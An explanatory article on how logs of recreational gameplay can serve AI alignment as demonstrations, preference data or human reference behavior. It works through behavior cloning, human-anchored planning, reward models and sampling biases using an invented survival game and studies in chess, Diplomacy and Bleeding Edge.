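# Recreational gameplay as a source of data for aligning AI

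## Game logs and the idea of reference behavior

Recreational play is play that people take up for enjoyment, without being hired or paid to produce data. When people play online, the company that runs the game usually keeps a detailed record, and some researchers and companies now treat these records as data for artificial intelligence (AI). A program can learn to play a game by copying the people who play it. It might also learn how those people cooperate, what they want, and what they will tolerate from one another. Learning this could help with AI alignment, the effort to get AI systems to act as people intend or would approve. How much it helps depends on what the records contain and how much people read into them.

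### What a log contains

A game log is a time-ordered record of game states, the actions players took and the outcomes. Take an invented online survival game, Thaw, in which players search a frozen island for food and fuel. When two of them meet, either may share supplies, steal them or walk away. A character who runs out of food dies, and the player starts again with nothing. A few lines of the log might look like this:

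| Time (14 March) | Player | Situation | Action | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20:31:07 | P417 | Has 3 food, 0 fuel; meets P082, who has 1 food, 2 fuel | Gives 1 food | P082 has 2 food |
| 20:31:22 | P082 | Has 2 food, 2 fuel; still with P417 | Gives 1 fuel | P417 has 1 fuel |
| 20:58:40 | P417 | Has 2 food, 1 fuel; finds P650 asleep with 5 food | Takes 4 food | P650 has 1 food |
| 21:14:03 | P650 | Has 1 food; wakes, nobody in sight | Quits | No later session |

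P417 helps P082 and robs P650 27 minutes later. Every entry is accurate, and the server collected them all without any player having to answer questions. But the log doesn't record friendships, so P082 may be a stranger or P417's brother. Perhaps P650 robbed P417 the week before, or perhaps P417 just likes playing a bandit.

Real logs vary a good deal in how much of the game they capture. The *Rated Games Dataset* from Lichess, a free online chess site, holds 7.14 billion games of standard chess, one per row. For chess variants, Lichess publishes a separate file for each month, so a researcher can tell when people played. Chess is a simple case because the moves are nearly everything a player can do. Pardus, an online game set in a futuristic universe where players trade, form alliances and fight, is closer to Thaw. *Emergence of Good Conduct, Scaling and Zipf Laws in Human Behavioral Sequences*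 (Thurner, Szell and Sinatra, 2012) reduces 1,238 days of Pardus records to eight actions that one player can direct at another: sending a message, trading, attacking, placing a bounty, and adding or removing a "friend" or "enemy" mark.

### Imitating, learning preferences, comparing

A developer who wants to build an AI character for Thaw, or, more ambitiously, an assistant that deals decently with strangers, could treat the log as a set of demonstrations. The developer would train a model to predict the action the person took from the situation in each line, a technique called behavior cloning. This procedure does not mark any action as better than another, so the model learns both to feed a player who is short of food (the line at 20:31:07) and to empty a sleeper's pack (the line at 20:58:40).

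The developer could instead read the log as evidence of preferences. The options P417 passed up would then matter as much as the one P417 took. P417 could have walked past P650, or taken one unit of food and left four. Researchers can write such a choice as a series of comparisons, with the chosen option beating each rejected one, and use them to train a reward model. This model learns from human choices to score options, and its scores then guide another model. The interactive stories in *Rushes* (Xu, Leandro and colleagues, 2026) suit this method well because each record lists the rejected options beside the chosen one. Thaw's log lists only what happened, so someone would have to work out from the rules what else P417 could have done, and then guess which options P417 had noticed.

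Researchers can also use the log to compare an AI agent with human players, without training a model on it. A researcher puts the agent on the island, counts how often it robs sleeping players, and compares that with the human rate. Guo, Ju and colleagues (2026) point out in *Experience-Sensitive Game Learning* that earlier work on games and language models has used human play both as demonstrations for training agents and as reference points that put a model's performance in context.

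Reference behavior is human behavior that developers train an AI system to match or judge it against. A logged action becomes reference behavior only when someone decides to use it that way, and different uses rest on different assumptions. Imitation makes sense if the recorded actions are worth repeating. Comparison doesn't require this, because the rate at which human players commit robbery is informative even to someone who deplores it, as long as nobody treats matching that rate as a success in itself.

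Learning preferences from gameplay requires that choices reveal what players want, and the alignment literature has tended to assume this rather readily. In *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) read 94 papers on aligning AI with human values and found that most never define values and rely heavily on preferences as a stand-in. They trace this to revealed preference theory in economics, which holds that an observer can infer people's goals or values from their behavior. Inferring preferences from a game log depends unusually heavily on that theory because the log contains only behavior, and no one asked players such as P417 to explain their choices.

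### What players do and what an AI should do

If a log showed that 60 percent of Thaw's players rob anyone they find asleep, that would be a descriptive finding about what players do. No log, however large, can settle the normative question of whether an AI should rob sleepers. Another ten million encounters would only make the 60 percent estimate more precise.

In practice it is easy to confuse the two, and the experiment by Guo and colleagues is a good example. They recruited 32 people, including master's and doctoral students, who played 709 games. (Recruited participants are not strictly recreational players, though the logs look much the same.) Each person learned either Four in a Row, Othello on a six-by-six board, or CircleCat, in which the player builds walls to trap a fleeing cat. All three games have an obvious move that tempts beginners and is often bad. In Othello it is the move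 that immediately flips the most discs. A program could score every legal move in every position, so the researchers could identify the positions where the best available move beat the obvious one by a set margin. They could then count how often a player chose something better than the obvious move in those positions.

People mostly improved with practice. Of the 11 Othello players, 10 got better at positions where one move clearly beat the rest. Four language-model agents designed to learn from their own experience also improved, but often lost those gains in later games.

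In their remarks on ethics, the researchers write that they use the human data as a behavioral reference "rather than as a normative judgment of participant ability". This protects the participants, since nobody should call a slow learner deficient based on a few games of Othello. Elsewhere, however, they write that the human results provide "a target for adaptive language agents", which ought to show the same kind of durable improvement. The researchers therefore use the same data to describe people and to set a standard for machines.

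Here I think the slide does little harm, for a reason that will not carry over to Thaw.

The scoring program rated the moves independently of the players. If all 32 players had become worse with practice, nobody would have wanted the agents to follow them. Thaw has no program that scores robbing a sleeper as a bad move, so a developer who turns the players' habits into a target has no independent score to check them against.

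One solution is to label the actions good or bad by hand, as Thurner and colleagues did with Pardus. They classed messages, trades, new friendships and forgiving enemies as good, and the four hostile actions as bad. By their totals, about 90 percent of some 6.8 million actions are good. But 5.6 million of these are messages, which they counted as good because hardly any pass between enemies. Without messages, 57 percent of the remaining actions are hostile, so good actions are the majority only if messages are counted as good.

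*What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) describes alignment as training models to behave according to human preferences and values, then shows that even a value as uncontroversial as truthfulness has conflicting definitions. Asking Thaw's players whether they approve of robbing sleepers would be more relevant than counting robberies, but they would probably disagree, and P650 can no longer be asked.

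### Why play attracts researchers

The most obvious attraction of gameplay data is its scale. *From Players to Participants* (Salouhou, Dubourg and colleagues, 2026), a review of games as tools for cognitive science, cites a market estimate that people spend 24 billion hours a week on video games. Its main example is Sea Hero Quest, a phone game about navigating by boat, which scientists used to study navigation in more than 4 million players. Salouhou and colleagues calculate that testing that many people in a laboratory for 15 minutes each would have taken one full-time doctoral student 500 years, and that paying them would have cost around €40 million. One co-author co-founded the studio that made the game, so the review may favor such games, but the arithmetic is correct.

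Play also has consequences, at least inside the game. An attack in Pardus can destroy another player's means of production, and a theft in Thaw can wipe out someone's progress for the whole evening, whereas answering a survey question about sharing has no such effect. Thurner and colleagues note that nothing reminds Pardus players that the game is logging them, so the data avoid the distortions of an interview or a laboratory. *The Richest Paradigm You're Not Using* (2026) makes a similar case for commercial games in general. Someone running an empire in a strategy game has to plan several moves ahead and keep switching between competing demands, without an experimenter having set the task.

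Much of the human data behind AI comes from people paid to label images or rate answers, and some of them now hand the work to a chatbot. *Economics of Sourcing Human Data* (Santy, Bhattacharya and colleagues, 2025) argues that relying more on pay will not fix this, because external rewards can crowd out the interest that makes people careful. It presents games as a promising alternative, because the designer's rules structure the data and people play because they want to. This is a position paper based on older psychology and examples such as Wikipedia, and it acknowledges that game records are noisy and will overrepresent some groups.

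The argument from motivation has a further difficulty. Players who care about what they are doing will play attentively, but what they care about may have little to do with what a developer hopes to learn. P417, for example, came to Thaw for an enjoyable evening and may have enjoyed robbing P650 most.

### From games with a purpose to gameplay for sale

In the 2000s, Luis von Ahn, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, developed the idea of getting useful work out of play. His 2005 dissertation gave the phrase "human computation" its modern meaning, which is having people solve the parts of a task that computers do badly, often through a game. In a 2007 talk, *Human Computation*, he compared the 7 million human-hours it took to build the Empire State Building with the billions that people spend on computer solitaire in a year. He suggested that some of that time could go into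 generating training data for computers, without the players realizing it. He called the resulting games "games with a purpose". The best known, the ESP Game, produced image labels by having two strangers try to type the same word for a picture.

Von Ahn wanted the players' answers and was not particularly interested in how they played. A well-designed game could check whether a picture contained a dog, but preferences are harder to check. Hacker and von Ahn's *Matchin* (2009) got around this by showing two players the same pair of images and asking each to click on the one the other would prefer. The game rewarded correct predictions and collected millions of judgments. These judgments were about other people's taste, so players with unusual preferences had good reason not to reveal them.

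By 2020 alignment researchers were looking for records of behavior itself. On 21 April that year, Stuart Armstrong (2020) posted a short request, *Databases of human behaviour and preferences?*, on the Alignment Forum, a website where researchers discuss how to align AI. He was working on ways to deduce human preferences and wanted data on more than a thousand real people making non-trivial decisions in fairly simple circumstances. His first example was people playing simple games.

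The suggestions included chess, online poker, eBay auctions, dating sites, recordings of people playing Minecraft, and the choice of a side in StarCraft. One respondent, Gordon Seidoh Worley, pointed to a 2018 contest for proposals to build a dataset of human values and said he had won it by arguing that the approach would not work.

In a reply, Charlie Steiner thought it "a little dull" for a game's score to be a good proxy for human value. If players only want to win, the log mostly shows how well they pursue a goal already set by the rules. Steiner preferred games with room for taste, such as The Sims, in which players build houses and run the lives of the people in them, or even just the screen where a player designs a character. But he also noted that games with room for self-expression tend to offer a huge number of possible actions, while the simplest creative tasks may involve too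 little planning to be interesting. This makes it hard to meet both of Armstrong's requirements, that decisions matter and that circumstances stay simple.

Companies have since started selling what Armstrong was asking for. The games company Gamelab's sales page, *Human Data*, offers logs of actions, game states and outcomes from what it says are 22 million monthly players, both for training AI and for comparing it with "human baselines". Investors have also backed General Intuition, which trains models on gameplay clips from its sister company Medal and raised $220 million in September 2026 at a valuation of $6.2 billion (Takahashi, *General Intuition raises another $220M at $6.2B valuation*, 2026). Gamelab also tells customers that its data apply well beyond games, which is a much larger claim than that the logs are accurate and would not follow from their accuracy.

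Before using the line at 20:58:40, a buyer of Thaw's log would need to know who P417 is and whether the file still includes people like P650, who gave up. The buyer would also need to know what taking food from a sleeper means in a game that invites players to steal, whether the players of that March regarded it as normal and would still do so a year later, and whether there was a prize that week for the fullest store. If the line is tagged "theft" or "toxic", the buyer would have to find out who tagged it and what they knew about the game.

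## How recorded play becomes a model or a yardstick

Once the buyer has answers to these questions, the easiest thing to build from Thaw's log is a program that imitates the players, because this requires no scores, labels or theory about why anyone plays.

### Copying the players

Behavior cloning works through the log one line at a time. The model receives a situation s and assigns a probability to each possible action. Training compares these probabilities with a, the action the player took, and adjusts the model's parameters θ to reduce the loss:

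L(θ) = −Σ log π_θ(a | s)

Here π_θ(a | s) is the probability the model assigned to the player's action, and the sum runs over every line in the log. An action adds nothing to the loss if the model assigned it a probability of 100 percent, and 4.6 if the model assigned it 1 percent.

Suppose that 60 percent of the people who find a sleeping player rob them, and that nothing else in the log distinguishes the robbers from the rest. The loss is lowest when the model gives robbery a probability of exactly 0.6. The finished agent's behavior then depends on a setting unrelated to the data. The agent robs 60 percent of sleepers, as people do, if it draws its actions at random from the predicted probabilities, but it robs all of them if it always takes the most likely action. Even though the model has learned everything it can about sleepers from the log, its best guess about any single encounter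 will be right only 60 percent of the time.

Chess has the longest record of this kind of work. In *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior*, McIlroy-Young, Sen and colleagues (2020) trained nine neural networks, called Maia, on games from Lichess. Each network learned from 12 million games between players in one rating band, with bands ranging from 1100 to 1900. A player's rating rises with wins and falls with losses, and the average on Lichess was 1525. The researchers then tested the networks on about 500,000 positions per band from other games, counting how often a network's first choice matched the player's move. They excluded opening moves, which many players memorize, and moves made with under 30 seconds on the clock. Each network was most accurate for players at or slightly above the level it had trained on, where it matched between 50.8 and 52.9 percent of moves.

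Ordinary chess programs did worse. Stockfish, one of the strongest, matched 33 to 41 percent of human moves. Programmers usually weaken such a program by limiting how far ahead it searches. This makes it lose more often, but it did not make Stockfish better at predicting weak players. At almost every level of human skill, the strongest versions of Stockfish predicted moves better than the weaker ones. An agent can therefore lose as often as a person does while making different moves. Adding search to Maia also lowered its accuracy by 5 to 10 percentage points.

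Tang, Jiao and colleagues (2024), in *Maia-2*, replaced the nine networks with a single one that takes both players' ratings as input. On their test games, the percentage of moves matched depended on the strength of the players as follows:

| Predictor | Skilled players (up to 1600) | Advanced players | Master players |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stockfish (search depth 15) | 36.9 | 39.8 | 44.6 |
| Maia trained on 1100-rated play | 51.5 | 49.1 | 45.9 |
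| Maia trained on 1900-rated play | 48.5 | 52.3 | 53.2 |
| Maia-2 | 51.7 | 54.2 | 53.9 |

*Playing Dumb* (2026) describes Maia-2's objective as matching human play at a given level, "including mistakes". A network set to 1100 would therefore fail if it avoided the blunders an 1100-rated player makes.

Later models do better, mostly by using more information. *Otter* (2026) takes in the earlier moves and the time on the clock, and matches 55.23 percent of moves, against a published average of 53.25 for Maia-2. With only the current position to go on, the same design manages 47.61. The most accurate predictor so far, according to *Matilda* (2026), is Maia-3. Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026), in *Chessformer*, report that it matches 57.1 percent of moves in a set of 884,049 positions from fast games, where Maia-2 matches 52.0 and the original Maia 51.6. (Otter's figure comes from different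 games, so the two newcomers can't be ranked on these numbers.)

The progress is uneven, however. Maia-3 is up to 5 percentage points more accurate on very strong players than earlier models that do not search, but at low and middle ratings its accuracy seems to level off at around 50 percent. Monroe and colleagues suggest that weaker players are simple to model but inconsistent, so a better network has little left to learn about them. *Learning to Imitate with Less* (2025) also attributes a ceiling far below 100 percent to inconsistency, since even the same amateur may choose different moves when facing a position twice.

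Some of this inconsistency is not chance. When Monroe and colleagues gave a small version of Maia-3 the previous seven positions, its accuracy rose from 54.0 to 55.4 percent, with most of the gain at low ratings, probably because the earlier moves contained information about the player. Further training on one person's games adds another 4 to 5 points, according to *Matilda*. The original method needed at least 5,000 games from that person, but a newer one needs only about 20.

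In Thaw, if P650 had robbed P417 the week before, a model with a longer memory might be able to predict the theft at 20:58:40 better than chance. Without that memory, the model learns an average over players with a grudge and players without one. A developer cannot tell from accuracy alone how much of the remaining error comes from missing information and how much from players who really could have made either choice.

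### Pulling a planner toward human play

A model trained to copy human players tends to play somewhat worse than they do. *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Bakhtin, Wu et al., 2022) reports that this has happened in chess, Go and the board game Diplomacy. An agent that plans ahead can play much better, but it may choose moves that no human partner would expect. The paper's solution is to let the agent plan but penalize it for departing from human play.

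Let Q(a) be the value the planner expects from action a, and let τ(a) be the probability that a person would take that action, as estimated by a clone. The agent chooses its own probabilities π(a) to make this quantity as large as possible:

Σ π(a) Q(a) − λ · KL(π ‖ τ)

The first term is the expected value of the agent's play. The second is a penalty based on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities lies from another:

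KL(π ‖ τ) = Σ π(a) log [π(a) / τ(a)]

The divergence is zero when the agent acts exactly as people do, and it grows as the agent favors actions that people rarely take. The number λ sets the price of each unit of divergence. At the best choice of π, shifting a little probability from one action to another can no longer bring any gain. This means that Q(a) − λ log [π(a) / τ(a)] must have the same value for every action, and rearranging gives:

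π(a) ∝ τ(a) · exp(Q(a) / λ)

The sign ∝ means that the right-hand sides still need scaling to add up to 1. The agent multiplies the human probability of each action by a factor that grows with the action's value.

Suppose that when two players meet awake in Thaw, people share 80 percent of the time and steal 20 percent, and that the planner assigns a value of 1 to sharing and 2 to stealing. With λ = 1, the weights are 0.8 × e¹ ≈ 2.17 for sharing and 0.2 × e² ≈ 1.48 for stealing. Scaled to sum to 1, they give probabilities of 0.60 and 0.40. With λ = 0.2, the weights are 0.8 × e⁵ ≈ 119 and 0.2 × e¹⁰ ≈ 4,405, and the probabilities become 0.03 and 0.97. A developer could truthfully describe both agents as anchored to the behavior of players who usually share, even though the second agent almost always steals.

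The value of λ can be interpreted only relative to the scale of Q, since doubling every Q has the same effect as halving λ. The anchor rules out an action only if τ gives it a probability of zero. One player in five steals, so the planner can still make stealing much more likely. The anchor pulls the agent toward whatever the players did, decent or not. If they had stolen 80 percent of the time, the agent with λ = 1 would steal 92 percent of the time.

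In Diplomacy, seven players compete for 34 supply centers on a map of Europe, all moving at once. Players usually negotiate between turns, but the "no-press" version forbids this, so they can signal that they want an ally only through their moves. The value of a move depends on what the other six players do, so the agent can't look up Q in advance. It has to estimate likely play for all seven together over many rounds of calculation, with each player's probabilities tied to a human anchor. Bakhtin and colleagues replaced the single λ with a range of values, reasoning that some players stay closer to typical human play than others.

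Programs have reached superhuman strength in chess and Go by playing against themselves. In two-player games like these, where one side's gain is the other's loss, a program that finds an equilibrium strategy won't lose on average, whatever the opponent does. This guarantee disappears once players can gain by cooperating. There may be a vast number of workable ways to cooperate, and people use only a few of them, which human records can show a program. Bakhtin and colleagues give language as the clearest example. Agents that learned to communicate only with one another would almost certainly not arrive at English.

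An earlier agent called DORA had this problem. Trained without human data, it became superhuman at a two-player version of Diplomacy. In the seven-player game, it did very well among copies of itself but poorly among six agents that played like people. Starting its training from a model that imitated human play helped, but its strategies still drifted away from those that work with people during self-play. Researchers have reported similar trouble in Hanabi, a cooperative card game.

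Keeping the anchor throughout training gave a much better result. Bakhtin and colleagues entered two versions of their agent, Diplodocus, in a 200-game tournament with 62 people, from beginners to experts. Each game had one program and six anonymous humans. The two versions had the highest average scores of all participants who played more than two games, and ranked first and third in a rating of all participants. This is strong evidence that game logs can help an agent cooperate with human players, because the other players were human and the agent had to rely on them.

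But the tournament scored players on how much of the map they held, and Diplodocus used the human data to raise that score. It predicts the other players' moves by assuming that many of them stay close to typical human play. It then chooses its own move with a low λ to take advantage of their predictability. A developer who wants an agent to treat players as they treat one another would have to keep λ high for the agent's own moves as well, and accept a lower score.

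### Turning one choice into several comparisons

The planner in Thaw took its values from somewhere, and so far the example has simply supplied them. If the developer wants to learn them from the players' choices, the usual tool is a reward model trained on pairs. Its standard form, named after Bradley and Terry, gives each option a score r and assumes that people prefer option A to option B with probability

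σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

Equal scores mean an even chance of winning, and a one-point lead means a 73 percent chance. Training adjusts the scores to minimize −Σ log σ(r(winner) − r(loser)) over all pairs.

A player in a game rarely has just two options. Pairing the chosen option with each rejected one turns a choice among k options into k − 1 pairs. P417 had three options and chose to rob P650 of four units of food, which gives two pairs: taking four units over taking one, and taking four units over walking away. The pairs don't show whether P417 would rather take one unit or walk away.

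This conversion assumes that the relative popularity of two options stays the same whatever else is on offer, which economists call "independence of irrelevant alternatives". If that holds, the pairs lead to the same scores as a model of the whole choice, given enough data. But it can easily fail. Suppose that 100 players find a sleeper and can only take four units of food or walk away, and that 60 take the food. Taking four beats walking away by 60 pairs to 40. An update to the game then lets players take three units as well, and the 60 robbers split evenly between three and four, while the other 40 players still walk away. Walking away now beats each kind of robbery by 40 pairs to 30, so the reward model gives it the highest score, even though just as many players rob the sleeper as before.

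Training also treats the pairs from one decision as if they were separate pieces of evidence. A choice among eleven options produces ten pairs, while a choice between two produces only one, so decisions with many options dominate the training unless the developer gives each of their pairs less weight.

The developer can also go wrong when using the scores. In the original version with two options, 60 percent of players rob, so robbery scores 0.41 higher than walking away. An agent that maximizes the score will rob every sleeper. Anchoring the agent to the human frequencies makes it rob less often, but still more often than players do. With λ = 1, it robs 69 percent of the time, because the players' choices count once in the anchor and again in the reward.

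### Why imitation was not enough in Bleeding Edge

In *Bleeding Edge*, an Xbox game for two teams of four, each team starts on a small island and uses one of three jump pads to reach the main one. In *Aligning Agents like Large Language Models*, Jelley, Cao and colleagues (2024) wanted an agent that would always use the same pad. They trained it in the stages that developers use for chatbots, beginning by having the model imitate a large body of human output and ending with feedback on its own behavior.

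The first stage was behavior cloning on 9,875 hours of ordinary play. The agent saw only the screen and learned to press the buttons that people pressed. In 1,000 trials it reached one of three jump pads 56 percent of the time, most often the middle one, as human players do. For the second stage, the researchers picked 300 successful runs, 100 for each pad, and trained the agent further on those. It then reached a pad 89 percent of the time and visited the three more evenly.

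That was still not what the researchers had asked for, and more data of the same kind would not have helped. The players used all three pads because the best one depends on where the opponents are, so an agent that copies them faithfully also uses all three. The recordings contained no information about which pad the researchers had in mind.

In the last stage they supplied that information by ranking 1,000 of the agent's own runs. Runs that reached the preferred pad came first, then those that reached another pad, then failures, with faster runs ahead of slower ones. They trained a reward model on pairs of these runs and then let the agent practice for the equivalent of about a day of play, reinforcing behavior that scored highly. With the left pad as the target, the agent learned to go there consistently. With the right pad, it succeeded only about 40 percent of the time. The selected runs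 had taught it almost never to go right when it started on the right-hand side, so it seldom earned the reward. The researchers fixed this by first training it to imitate the top-scoring fifth of its own runs.

Jelley and colleagues mention the undesirable habits of novice and malicious players as another reason to go beyond imitation, but their experiment did not test this. A simple rule, rather than people, ranked the runs. The researchers estimated that a person could have made the hundred or so comparisons needed for an accurate reward model in under an hour, partly because anyone can see which pad an agent has reached. To rank play in Thaw, someone would have to decide whether robbing a sleeper is worse than letting a teammate starve, and that would be the hard part.

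### Measuring agents against people

The same game has also served as a yardstick. In *Toward Human-AI Alignment in Large-Scale Multi-Player Games*, Sharma, Davidson and colleagues (2024) analyzed about 100,000 human games of *Bleeding Edge* and trained an agent by behavior cloning on 7,907 hours of play. They used the loss given above, summed over twelve buttons and two joysticks. They evaluated the agent by whether it made the same kinds of decision as a person, rather than by how often it pressed the same button.

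For this, the researchers wrote rules that pick out moments when a player has two options, such as attacking a healthy enemy nearby or running from it. They recorded which option the player took and how soon. Similar rules covered the choice between exploring the map and going for a known goal, and between playing alone and playing with or against others. The researchers then plotted the players so that those with similar habits lie close together.

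People varied a good deal. All ran more than they fought, but some were clearly more aggressive, and this difference affected the map far more than their scores did. The agent's games looked much alike. It hardly ever attacked and mostly played alone, while people often cooperated or fought in groups.

The contrast in variety is less surprising than it sounds, because it compares 123 people with a single network. The maps are based on 637 games by those people, who had each played the same character at least three times, and 116 games by the agent. Sharma and colleagues call these 116 "AI players", but they are all the same network, started from different moments in recorded games and run for a minute at a time. The network also chooses each action using only the last 128 images, which would make it hard to maintain a personal style even if it had learned several. Its failure to fight is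 more informative, because the people it copied did fight.

Still, the method detects differences that a single average would miss. A Thaw agent that robbed 60 percent of sleepers would match the human rate. But that rate might come from a few players who steal often and a majority who never do, so no actual player would behave like the agent. Whether a developer should want to restore that variety is a separate question, since it would include the players who steal often.

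A score for human performance can be just as ambiguous. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Game2Player*, turned 568 free web games into test environments and kept 50 of them, with 287 tasks, as a benchmark for AI agents. They trained their own agents on play by other AI systems, because recording people is expensive. People came in only for the comparison:

| Player | Average progress on a task | Tasks completed |
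|---|---|---|
| Human participants | 69.4% | 51.8% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol (low effort) | 62.7% | 39.0% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (low effort) | 58.9% | 38.3% |
| Game2Player-9B, the trained agent | 31.2% | 15.0% |

The first row covers 15 volunteers who answered advertisements. They had up to ten minutes for each attempt, and only their first attempt at a task counted. The games ran in real time for the volunteers but paused before each action for the AI models. Jiang and colleagues therefore call the human scores a reference for first-time play "rather than an upper bound". The volunteers tried about 20 tasks each, or just under 300 in total, so for nearly all of the 287 tasks the human score is one person's first try.

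On a second benchmark, GameWorld, the same comparison lists human scores of 82.6 percent progress and 77.1 percent of tasks completed. Those scores come from one expert who had studied the rules and practiced the controls. A model that exceeded the human scores on both benchmarks would have beaten newcomers on the first and a specialist on the second. Neither set of scores represents people who play a game regularly because they like it, but game logs could provide that third standard.

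### Predicting players and behaving well

All of these methods reward a model, at some point, for getting closer to what people did. Chatbots are trained differently, in that a developer first trains a base model to predict text and then adjusts it toward answers that people approve of. The adjusted version is usually called "aligned". Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026), in *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, tested which version better predicts what people do.

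Researchers compared 120 pairs of models, each with a base model and an aligned one from the same provider. Each model read the rules of a game and the play so far, and the researchers extracted the probability it gave to each of the person's possible answers, such as accepting or rejecting an offer. They tested the models on 10,050 decisions by people in bargaining, persuasion, price negotiation and two classic games played over ten rounds. They excluded some pairs because neither model could predict the decisions at all well. In the remaining comparisons, the base model predicted better 213 times and the aligned model 22 times.

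The base models still won 105 comparisons to 3 when the researchers told the models to predict what a human would do, so the aligned models probably didn't lose just because they were saying what they themselves would do. The base models also won when both models in a pair received the same plain text.

The result reversed in simpler settings. Aligned models were better at predicting one-off games, choices between lotteries, and the first round of longer games, before the players had any history. Shapira and colleagues think that people stay closer to textbook solutions in these settings, and that alignment training pushes a model's predictions toward those solutions too. Over several rounds, people retaliate, return favors and bluff, and a model trained toward approved answers underestimates how much. This explanation fits the pattern well, but the comparison cannot show that training toward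 approved answers is the cause, because the aligned models had usually been through other further training as well.

The study shows that training a model toward what people approve of can make it worse at predicting what they do. It measured predictions, so it does not show that the aligned models would have behaved better in the games. For Thaw, the main danger is that choosing a model for its accuracy in predicting players will make the agent behave worse. The most accurate model will predict when players take revenge and whom they rob, and if the developer also uses it to control the agent, the agent will do these things too.

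An agent can use one set of assumptions to predict the other players and another to choose its own moves. Diplodocus already does this, although it does so to win the game. An agent in Thaw that expects a stranger to steal could likewise keep its food out of reach and still share some of it. The expectation would come from the log, but the developer would have to find the reason for sharing somewhere else.

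## Who plays, who stays and whose play is kept

An agent that learns from Thaw's players to expect strangers to steal may be wrong about other people. Whether others would act the same way depends partly on how those players came to be in the log. They heard about the game, tried it and kept playing for their own reasons, rather than being picked at random. This self-selection can fill a log with people who differ from everyone else in the habits a developer wants to study.

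That does no harm if the agent will only meet Thaw's current players, since the server records all of them. It becomes a problem when someone uses the log to draw conclusions about people in general.

### From hearing of a game to filling its log

A game's players are the people it reaches who want to try it, and they can differ greatly from the wider population. During the last 45 days before the 2012 US presidential election, Wang, Rothschild and colleagues (2013) ran a daily poll on the Xbox that any user could answer. Men made up 93 percent of the sample but 47 percent of voters, and people aged 18 to 29 made up 65 percent of the sample but 19 percent of voters. The figures don't show whether the people missing from the sample never saw the poll or saw it and declined. Game logs have the same limitation, because someone who never starts a game leaves no record of why.

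Players then leave, as P650 did after the robbery. Suppose 100 players each find one sleeper a week, and 60 of them rob the sleeper they find. If 20 of the other 40 quit in disgust, the robbery rate rises from 60 to 75 percent, although no player has changed their behavior. An analyst who looks only at the remaining players and ignores those who left introduces what statisticians call survivorship bias.

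The same illusion is well documented in opinion polls. In 2012, most polls showed large swings between the two presidential candidates, especially around their first debate. In *The Mythical Swing Voter*, Gelman, Goel and colleagues used surveys that included repeated interviews with the same people, and found that campaign events changed who answered more than how people meant to vote. Gelman explains elsewhere that supporters are more willing to answer when their candidate is doing well, which makes small changes of opinion look large. A developer who sees robbery increase after an update to Thaw should therefore compare the same players before and after it.

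Those who stay don't contribute equally either. The Xbox poll collected 750,148 interviews from 345,858 people. Just over 30,000 of them answered five times or more, so about 9 percent of people supplied at least a fifth of the interviews. Contributions can differ much more in games, because players aren't limited to one session a day. If 90 casual players of Thaw each find one sleeper and ten regulars each find 90, the regulars account for 91 percent of the encounters. A clone trained with equal weight on every line will mostly learn how those ten people behave.

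A developer can correct this by dividing the weight of each line by the number of lines its player contributed. The weighted log is better for describing the typical player, but the unweighted log is a better guide to what will happen to someone who enters Thaw, because they will mostly run into regulars. Weighting can't help when a method needs thousands of games from each person, like the early one for modeling individual chess players, because only the most devoted players have enough games to be included.

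Most online games also influence who meets whom. Chess sites usually pair players of similar strength, so their logs contain few examples of a master exploiting a beginner's mistakes. Dota 2, a team battle game, also uses a behavior score based on past conduct. Suppose half of Thaw's players always steal and half always share. With random pairing, about half of all meetings would be between a thief and a sharer. If the server matched players by past conduct, those meetings would almost disappear, and the log would hardly ever show how a generous player responds to theft. This gap would matter most to a developer whose agent has to deal with strangers.

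### Medal and the moments people save

A server records uneventful play as well as dramatic moments, but Medal, the app from which General Intuition gets its gameplay clips, keeps only what its users choose to save and share or what its software selects. GamesBeat's *General Intuition raises $320M at $2.3B valuation for AI frontier models* reports that Medal had more than 17 million monthly players, and by September 2026 Takahashi reported that it was on track for 3 billion uploads a year. That is about 15 clips a month for each active player.

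Along with video, the clips contain a record of the player's actions. Medal says its software translates key presses and controller inputs into simple verbs, such as "jump" or "rudder-left", and discards the originals. The company also uses events such as "goal was scored". It says recording stops when a player switches to another window, and that it tries to ignore anything the player types. This is a sensible way to protect passwords, but it also means an apology or a threat typed to another player won't appear among the recorded actions, even if it is legible in the video.

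General Intuition uses this material to train action models, which are behavior clones that work from what is on the screen, and world models, which predict how a scene will change in response to an action. Its chief executive, Pim de Witte, expects the resulting skills to be useful in robots as well as games.

Medal's *Opt-Out of AI Training* states that the company may use uploaded clips and the data attached to them while a setting called "AI Research and Development" is on, and that users can turn it off at any time. According to Medal, opting out also removes all of a user's past data, but this promise does not mention models that have already learned from the data.

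Medal's terms were not always so explicit. Dimalsing (2024), in *Information is provided about what kind of information they collect*, copied the company's privacy policy to a website that reviews terms of service. For uploaded clips, that version listed purposes such as viewing, commenting and sharing, but not AI training. People who uploaded clips at the time may not have expected them to be used to train AI.

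The setting also belongs to the uploader. If P417 uploads a clip of the theft at 20:58:40, P650's own preference about AI training has no effect, even though P650 is in the clip too. Opting out adds another stage of selection among uploaders, since it removes the people who mind AI training most.

Players choose which clips to save, and this is a bigger problem for anyone interested in conduct. Latent Space's *World Models & General Intuition*, the notes to a podcast interview with de Witte, describes the collection as 3.8 billion highlight clips of "peak human gameplay". Suppose Thaw's players share in 800 out of 1,000 meetings and steal in the other 200. If they save 5 percent of the meetings where they steal, because a theft makes a good story, but only 0.5 percent of those where they share, they will upload ten clips of stealing and four of sharing. A clone trained on these clips and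 unable to tell the meetings apart would steal in 71 percent of meetings, while the players steal in 20 percent.

Software can introduce a similar skew without anyone showing off. Overwolf offers a clipping tool, Outplayed, with a mode that saves highlights around events such as kills, deaths and wins. This catches failures as well as triumphs, but still leaves out a quiet walk home with the shopping. (Outplayed can also record whole matches, which would avoid the problem if enough people used that mode.)

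The skew is an advantage for some purposes. De Witte points out that on any given day his company sees more accidents in simulators than happen in the whole United States. A model can't learn to recover from a skid without examples of skids, and ordinary driving contains few. A model trained on a collection of unusual moments may therefore learn very well how such moments unfold but poorly how often they occur.

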